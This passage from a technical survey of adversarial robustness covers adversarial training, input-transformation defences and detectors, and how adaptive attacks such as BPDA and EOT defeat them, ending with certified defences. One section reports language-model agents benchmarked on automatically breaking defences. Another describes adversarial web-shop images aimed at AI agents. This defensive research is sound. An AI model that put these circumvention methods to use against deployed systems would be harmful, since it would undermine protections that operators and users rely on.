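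To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops too far. With a more elaborate single-step method, the resets prevented every collapse and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Without them, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The resets don't fix plain FGSM training, where the running average can eventually drift too. Pan's explanation of why the average stays safe therefore doesn't fully apply to the network on which Pan measured the collapse.

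The risk grows with the perturbation limit. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training gave 74.72% robust accuracy at 2/255 but 0.00% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was 80.23%. A random starting point didn't prevent the collapse at 12/255. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the step, kept 30.17% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 62.56%.

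### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

In PRBench, the ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 94.85% after ordinary training and 83.83% after PGD training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) looked for the same drop in 186 robust models from RobustBench, 90 of which had an ordinary counterpart with exactly the same architecture and a published clean accuracy. On average, the robust models were 8 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, 9 points less accurate on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, and 14 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. These figures come from different training setups, so they isolate the effect of adversarial training less well than PRBench does.

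Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who argued that the trade-off is inherent. In a simplified version of their argument, each input has one strong feature and 900 weak ones. The label and the strong feature are each +1 or −1, and they match 95% of the time. Each weak feature equals 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all 900 largely cancels the noise, and the average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

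An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label, which gives their average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the weak features has 99.9% clean accuracy and 0.1% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial training favours the second classifier, even though its clean accuracy is almost 5 points lower.

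The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but it doesn't establish that photographs have one of this size. People still recognise the objects in most images after a change of 8/255, so the information needed for a correct label usually survives. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness creates part of the conflict, because it requires the same output everywhere within the limit, even where the right answer should change. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so changing the definition did not remove the gap in practice.

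Developers can also recover some clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS does this and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the 94.78% of RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, although MixedNUTS uses much larger networks.

### More data and larger networks

If the trade-off were fixed, a developer could improve one kind of accuracy only by giving up some of the other. Extra training images have improved both. These are RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width:

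| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | With extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| PreActResNet-18 | With synthetic images (2021) | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | With synthetic images (2021) | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | With synthetic images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
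| WideResNet-70-16 | With synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Extra images help because adversarially trained networks overfit badly, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. In PRBench, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 was 25 points more accurate under attack on its training images than on test images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 in its example, and then falls as training continues. Stopping early limits the drop, but new images address its cause, because the network can't simply memorise how to resist attacks on a small set.

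Synthetic images can serve this purpose even if the image generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, because it produces variations that are not in the training set. *Initial Query*, a language model prompt by Nicholas Carlini, includes an older copy of the leaderboard that lists 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the original training set, for the two best models of 2023.

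The three networks from 2021 in the table come from one paper and differ mainly in size. The largest has nearly 8 points more robust accuracy than the smallest but only 1.4 points more clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had also found that capacity matters for adversarial training. The network has to fit all the permitted perturbations of each image, not just the original, which requires a more complicated decision boundary.

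### The best current results

These are the highest robust accuracies in RobustBench's tables:

| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

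On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best robust accuracy was 59.53% for models from 2019, 66.56% for those from 2021 and 71.07% for those from 2023. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 29.22%, about half the current best.

The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the record-holding model first, and Bunzel noted in July that the newest model on RobustBench was two years old. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

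Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, presumably because the leaderboard uses the lowest accuracy under any known attack, and an attack stronger than AutoAttack lowered the figure. On ImageNet, MeanSparse has 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack and is listed at 58.92% on RobustBench. Small differences at the top of the leaderboard therefore depend on how thoroughly researchers have attacked each model.

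### Training on random noise instead

Adding random noise to the training images is an alternative that takes much less compute. PRBench compares the two approaches across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. It measures both robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness, which is the average share of random perturbations that leave a correctly classified input's label unchanged.

Training on random noise gives almost no protection against an attacker. In PRBench, a ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise had 94.17% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training also outperformed noise training on random noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides probabilistic robustness as a by-product, and suggest that separate training methods for it may have limited practical use.

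Their measure leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong without noise, which favours models with low clean accuracy. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of all test images that a model labels correctly under noise. It ignores cases where noise happens to correct a wrong label. These are the results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform test noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12 per value:

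| Training | Label kept, noise 0.03 | Label kept, noise 0.12 | Correct overall, noise 0.03 | Correct overall, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 99.41% | 85.32% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

By this estimate, the PGD-trained model's accuracy under weak noise is about 9 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. Under strong noise, it only matches the model trained on Gaussian noise. A developer who expects noisy cameras but no attackers would therefore do better to train on Gaussian noise, and adversarial training is worthwhile only if someone might choose the perturbation deliberately.

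### Changes absent from training

Adversarial training makes a classifier robust mainly to the kind of perturbation used in training. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained against, but its accuracy fell to 2.4% under Square Attack with an ℓ2 limit of 2.5.

The ℓ2 limit of 2.5 and the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 8.4, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit. But an attacker with the ℓ2 limit can turn six pixels from black to white, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. The network's training did not include such changes.

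Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on images altered by changes that nobody optimised, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three adversarially trained models. They cite one possible explanation, which is that adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail (high spatial frequencies) and more on broad variations in brightness (low spatial frequencies), which fog washes out.

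Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, a WideResNet-70-16 trained adversarially under ℓ∞ with extra images reaches 82.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.46% for RobustBench's ordinary model. Some of that gain may come from the extra images and the larger network. On corrupted ImageNet images, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 reaches 36.09%, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

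## Defences that alter inputs or outputs, and detectors

Adversarial training is slow and lowers clean accuracy, so many researchers have looked for defences that protect a classifier with little or no retraining. A developer can clean up the input before classification, change or hide the confidence scores, or add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Many of these defences did well in their developers' tests but failed against attackers who knew how they worked. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and explained why most had looked robust.

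### Simplifying the image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives attackers room to work in. (They are a different team from the one behind ARS-OPT.) One of their remedies is to reduce the bit depth, the number of brightness levels per colour. An ordinary image has 8 bits, or 256 levels. With 3 bits there are only eight, at 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the defender rounds every value to the nearest one:

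g(x) = round(7x) / 7

If a squeezer rounds each pixel to the nearest seventh, a pixel at 0.40 becomes 3/7, or 0.43. If an attacker raises the pixel by 0.031 (about 8/255) to 0.431, it still rounds to 0.43, so the change disappears. A pixel at 0.49 also becomes 0.43, but the same attack raises it to 0.521, which rounds to 4/7, or 0.57. The classifier then receives a change of 0.14, more than four times the attacker's change. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review, warns that a poorly built squeezer can enlarge a perturbation in this way.

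If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 22% of them would move to the next level, 0.143 away. The average change would still be 0.22 × 0.143 ≈ 0.031, so the attack would be almost as effective against a linear model with many inputs. Rounding helps more on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white and a small change seldom pushes them past a rounding threshold. Rounding can also stop a minimum-norm attack on other images, probably because such an attack moves the image only just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance may restore the right label.

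Spatial smoothing makes neighbouring pixels more alike. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. In a neighbourhood of nine pixels, the median hardly changes if an attacker turns one dark pixel white, but it rises by 0.031 if the attacker raises all nine by that amount. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that smoothing worked well against ℓ0 attacks, while reduced bit depth worked better against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches, even if they are far apart in the image.

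JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. It computes these strengths by applying a discrete cosine transform to each block of 8 by 8 pixels, as in Liu and colleagues' hard-label attack. It rounds the highest-frequency patterns most coarsely, which removes many small perturbations at those frequencies.

Total variance minimisation discards some of the pixels at random and fills the gaps by finding an image that agrees with the remaining pixels and has small differences between neighbouring pixels. The attacker can't know which pixels will be kept. Guo and colleagues, who proposed this defence, also tried image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. With their strongest transformations, an ImageNet network kept more than 60% accuracy under attack.

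Thermometer encoding replaces each input value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. Adding 0.031 to 0.66 gives 0.691 and leaves the code unchanged, but adding it to 0.68 gives 0.711, which has a seventh 1. The developer has to train a network on these codes. The encoding's inventors wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* blamed for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, they measured 50% robust accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

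### Rebuilding the image with a generative model

A generative model learns what typical images look like, so a defender can use one to replace a suspicious image with a similar but more typical one. PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The defence goes through the image in order and sets each value to the most probable one within a fixed distance of its input value. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, for perturbations of up to 0.031.

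Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Given an input x, the defender runs gradient descent to find the z for which G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. If the generator can only produce clean digits, it can't reproduce the attacker's noise.

Both defences assume that adversarial examples are unlike anything the generative model would produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that this is false for Defense-GAN by finding images that its generator produced and the classifier mislabelled, even though they were close to real digits.

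### Distillation and hidden scores

Defensive distillation, introduced by Papernot and colleagues, changes the training labels and the final softmax. The softmax gets an extra setting, the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature brings the confidence scores closer together. The developer

1. trains a network at a high temperature, for example 100;
2. uses its confidence scores as labels for the training images, in place of a single right answer;
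3. trains another network on those labels at the same temperature;
4. sets the temperature back to 1 when the new network goes into use.

A network with two labels needs logits that are 140 apart to give a confidence of 0.80 at a temperature of 100. At a temperature of 1, the same logits give a confidence within about 10⁻⁶¹ of 1, so the gradient rounds to zero, as it does for the multiplied classifier in the section on full-access attacks. Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is largest, so the last step of distillation leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Carlini and Wagner overcame the defence by computing their loss on the logits, and HopSkipJump did so without needing the network's gradients.

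A developer can also round the scores before returning them, which hides the tiny changes that ZOO measures but not larger ones. In the linear example, a service that rounds to one decimal returns 0.8 at (0.9, 0.4, 0.5). When the first value falls by about 0.15, the confidence drops below 0.75 and the output changes to 0.7. An attacker can locate that point with a binary search, much as a decision-based attacker locates the decision boundary. Flipping the label by changing only the first value would take a change of 0.7, so even heavily rounded scores give the attacker a signal before the label changes.

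Returning only the label, without scores, removes that signal but doesn't move the decision boundary. The same adversarial examples still exist, and decision-based attacks can find them by locating points where the label changes. The attacker only needs more queries, as the comparison between RayS and Square Attack showed.

### Detectors

A detector only has to decide whether an input is suspicious, which sounds easier than labelling it correctly. Xu and colleagues used their squeezers mainly for detection. They ran the classifier on the original image and its squeezed versions, and rejected the image if the confidence scores differed by more than a threshold. Against eleven attacks whose users did not know about the defence, the combined detector caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary images. That error rate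 could be a problem when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the operator would reject about 50 ordinary images for every adversarial one.

Other developers train the detector. Grosse and colleagues generated adversarial examples from the training set, added them as an extra class called "adversarial" and retrained the classifier. Gong and colleagues instead trained a separate network to classify inputs as adversarial or normal. A detector can also work from activations, the numbers that the classifier's inner layers compute. For example, Ma and colleagues proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic based on an input's distances to its neighbours, to tell the activations of adversarial inputs from those of normal ones.

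Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One didn't know a detector existed, one knew the detector and its parameters, and one knew how the developer had trained the detector but had to build a substitute detector.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. In this test on MNIST, Grosse's detector caught 98.5% of adversarial examples and Gong's caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, for which their developers had made no claims, catching 70% of adversarial examples meant also rejecting 40% of ordinary images.

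The informed attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Gong's detector outputs a number D that is positive for suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more label, with the logit

(D + 1) · (largest logit of the classifier)

If the largest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra label's logit is 12, so the combined model outputs the extra label. If D is −0.5, the extra label's logit is only 4, and the model outputs the classifier's own label. Any input that gets the attacker's chosen label from the combined model has therefore also passed the detector, so Carlini and Wagner could run their usual attack on the combined model. They chose this formula because no penalty weight works when the size of the loss varies wildly. More obvious loss functions often made a detector look far more robust than it was.

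The attack succeeded every time against both detectors. On MNIST, the mean ℓ2 perturbation rose from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 with Grosse's and 2.31 with Gong's. On CIFAR-10, it rose by less than 5%. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against the informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The attacker who had to build a substitute also got past them, so keeping the parameters secret is not enough.

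### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Adversarial training largely survived the tests of Athalye and colleagues, while the input transformations and generative models did not. The difference was in the gradients. They speak of obfuscated gradients when a defence's design deprives attackers of useful gradients, and they describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or causes numerical errors. Rounding to 3 bits is an example. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and at the thresholds it doesn't exist.
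- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the input or the network at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as PixelDefend's pass through the whole image. The chain acts like an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks or grows at every stage.

They also list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

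- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs, although it could replace the image with any other.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

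The second of these appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples computed on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

The list is useful for catching errors, but a defence that shows none of the five signs can still obfuscate its gradients. Athalye and colleagues said so, yet it became common to treat the absence of the signs as sufficient evidence that a defence does not obfuscate gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this practice, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network.

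### How attackers get around them

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model unchanged to get its output. To compute the gradient, the attacker then replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that gives similar values. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so the simplest stand-in for a cleaning step g is a function that returns its input unchanged:

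∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Suppose a developer adds 3-bit rounding to the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 2) and bias −1. The input (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) becomes (0.86, 0.43, 0.57), with a score of 1.43. Rounding makes the true gradient zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged and the evaluator records the point as robust. With the stand-in, the gradient has the same signs as in the undefended classifier. FGSM at ε = 0.3 then gives (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), which rounds to (0.57, 0.71, 0.14) and has a score of −0.29. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the predicted class is about 0.286, compared with 0.28 for the undefended classifier, so rounding adds almost no robustness.

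The attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. Attacks that also used it on the forward pass were many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend. Because the stand-in makes each gradient slightly wrong, the attack may need more steps than usual.

Against random defences, the attacker averages. In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws several random transformations t, computes the gradient for each and follows the mean:

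∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

An attacker can target a randomised defence by finding a perturbation that works for most random draws instead of one. Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet network by enlarging each image to a random size and padding it at a random position, which allows about 12,500 combinations. They dismissed an attack over a large number of these combinations as "computationally impossible". But an attacker only needs a sample of the combinations at each step.

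Reparameterisation is a third remedy, for vanishing and exploding gradients. If a defence projects every image onto the set that a generator can produce, the attacker searches within that set by varying the generator's input, z. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, so the attacker wouldn't need a gradient through the projection.

### Results for the nine defences

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

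| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG, bit depth, total variance and others) | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
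| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The attacks on the input transformations and Defense-GAN had small ℓ2 limits. The other attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, except the one on cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015. These figures are for each defence without added adversarial training.

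BPDA alone broke JPEG compression and reduced bit depth. Breaking total variance minimisation and image quilting, which are random and have no derivative, required both BPDA and EOT. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's units at random. Its developers had tested it only with single gradient steps, and averaging ten gradients per step broke it. The LID detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier, so defeating it didn't require an adaptive attack.

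Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy because its search for the closest generated image is imperfect. The search often altered adversarial examples produced by the generator, which a perfect search would have left unchanged. A different attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues consider the principle behind the defence broken, since a perfect version would have 0% accuracy.

Combining these defences with adversarial training worked no better than adversarial training alone. PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier. The accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The training examples for the encoded network came from a weak attack, so it learned to resist only that attack.

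### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues concluded that every proposal for a defence should include an adaptive attack, designed after the developer has fixed all the defence's details. They also recommended running many attacks and counting an image as robust only if none of them fools the classifier. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under each attack but 0% by this count.

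In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Most of the defences had been evaluated with attacks that their authors described as adaptive, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the specific defence.

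A defence's developer has a poor incentive to do this tuning, because a successful attack would undermine the developer's own paper. The developer also has to rule out every attack, which is harder than an outsider's task of finding one that works. The failure of all thirteen defences doesn't mean that every such defence fails, because the researchers chose which ones to examine.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

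A more recent defence went through the same cycle. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure was close to the best on RobustBench.

Their defence makes copies of the image at four resolutions, adds noise, small shifts and colour changes to each, and gives the whole stack to one network. It then collects predictions from many of the network's layers, because an attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves earlier layers still seeing a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions:

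1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits.
2. Subtract each label's highest value across the layers.
3. For each label, output the third-highest value that remains.

Suppose four layers give "dog" a logit of 4 and "car" a logit of 1, and an attacker has pushed a fifth layer's logits to 0 and 50. The averages are 3.2 for dog and 10.8 for car, so a plain average would give the wrong label. Under CrossMax, dog gets 0 and car gets −3, so the extreme layer has no influence. As the attacker raises one layer's prediction, the third-highest score may come from a different layer, which makes the attacker's objective hard to optimise with gradients.

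In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used a unit test to check the defence's original evaluation. They replaced the model's last layer and retrained it so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should have found one every time, but it succeeded in only 60% of the tests.

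They next built a stronger attack from known parts. The main trick was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, compute adversarial examples on that easier model and transfer them to the real one. These are the results on 100 images per dataset, where each row from "Plain average" onwards adds to the one before:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
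| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, different loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Adding a variant based on APGD lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

The first version of this attack ran for up to 20 rounds and mistakenly measured the 8/255 limit in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) found perturbations of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error, and they now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program. The table gives the corrected figures.

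Fort replied that the defence keeps "non-trivial" robustness. With a stronger version of the model and properly limited attacks, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than 13.6% but less than half the original claim, and his attack may not have been the strongest possible. He also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as errors. When he showed a lecture audience altered images of a house and the sea, most people labelled them a road and a mountain, as the model had. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of labels, so the test can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

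Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also hoped that a model whose perturbations look meaningful to people would be robust. Robust models often have this property, but here a model had it despite having very little robustness.

### Automating the attack

A language model might be able to break defences if doing so is now mostly a matter of applying known techniques carefully. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark to test this. They searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 diverse defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

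The language model gets the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and has to produce altered images. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its clean value. This is a looser standard than the ones above, and Carlini and colleagues caution that a success is not a definitive break, since they may have run some defences with poor settings.

The agent worked in four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a standard form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11, for a final success rate of about 21%. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the model never found the right fix. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

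In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher scores:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models scored almost the same on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. A test using only tidy code would not have shown most of that progress. The scores are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do. The project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

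These results qualify the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but don't refute it. Gradient-free attacks, which require no understanding of the defence, break some of the 51 defences, and others had published breaks that may have been in the models' training data. Such contamination seems to have mattered little in early 2025, because giving the model the attack paper hardly improved its results.

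### Defending against weaker attackers

Developers have responded to the record of broken defences in several ways. Xu and colleagues claimed only that feature squeezing would make an informed attacker's task considerably harder. They also point out that an operator who notices failed attempts can block the sender before one succeeds, as in stateful detection. Ma and colleagues told Athalye's team that they had not intended LID as a defence. The quilting defence's developers suggested that it might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it rebuilt the images.

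*Attack as Defense* (2021) proposes a detector based on how easily further attacks change an input's label, since adversarial examples tend to lie close to the decision boundary. According to the paper, an attacker can evade the detector by aiming for high confidence, but this makes the perturbation larger, so the paper recommends adding a second detector that specialises in large perturbations. Evading both at once may be harder, but combined defences have a poor record. Athalye and colleagues write that an ensemble is usually not much stronger than its strongest member, and *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles of input transformations did not provide the expected robustness under adaptive attack.

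These defences are most useful against an attacker who doesn't know about them or can't adapt. An attacker who computes adversarial examples on a downloaded substitute and sends them unchanged resembles the unaware attacker in Xu and colleagues' tests, where squeezing caught most attempts. The transformations take little compute and don't change the classifier, so a developer loses little by adding them, as long as nobody counts the result as white-box robustness.

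How well these defences work depends on whether the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that process images of web-shop pages, where the attacker is whoever supplies the page's content. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression, 39.6% with added random noise, and 87.5% with a purifier called DC-4, close to DC-4's 90% on unaltered pages. When the attacker knew about the transformation and used BPDA or averaging, accuracy fell to 8.3% with JPEG compression and 12.1% with noise. The tests covered only 60 cases, but the drops are too large to be chance. A shop owner could try the stronger attack after merely guessing that an agent compresses its screenshots.

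## Certified defences

A certificate for an input consists of a norm, a radius and a proof that no perturbation smaller than the radius changes the classifier's label. The distance formula already provides one for the linear classifier used throughout, since it proves that no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.47 can flip the label. Unlike the defences in the previous section, a correct certificate holds however good the attack is and however much the attacker knows.

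Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of an eight with 200 PGD steps and ten restarts at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search within the same limit found an image that it classified as a two.

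Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the evaluator can prove robustness at a given radius. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under attack. Most certification methods are incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify inputs that are robust, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Complete methods can determine whether any given input is robust, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

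### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a new classifier built from an existing one. The base classifier f can be any network. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input and outputs the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c)

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value. Suppose f gives the noisy input its most likely label with probability at least p, and every other label with probability at most q. Then g keeps its label for all perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below

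R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The probabilities of the other labels add up to at most 1 − p, so q can be 1 − p, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs, and all we know about f is that it gives the top label to at least 90% of the original cloud. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows which f loses most from the move. It is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ, with all of the other 10% on the side towards which the cloud moves. After a move of length r, the share of the cloud that keeps the top label is

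Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, this share is 75% at r = 0.3 and falls to 50% at r = 0.64. Any other f with the same p gives the top label at least as large a share at each r, so the top label stays in the majority for every r below 0.64.

The theorem holds for any network architecture. Its radius is the largest provable from these probabilities alone, since f could be the worst-case classifier consistent with them. For a linear classifier, the radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. Under noise with σ = 0.5, the classifier from the earlier examples keeps its positive label with probability 0.82, and the formula gives the true distance of 0.47.

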